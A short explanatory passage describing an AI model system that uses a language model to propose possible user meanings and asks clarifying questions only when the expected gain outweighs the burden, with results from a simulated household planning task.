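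In their system, a language model proposes a small set of things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's likely answers and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage, much as the Minecraft assistant could build a wall and wait to see whether the person objected.

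The prior in this system consists of whatever interpretations the language model proposes. An interpretation that the model leaves out has no effect on the assistant's decision, though the model can add new ones as the conversation continues.
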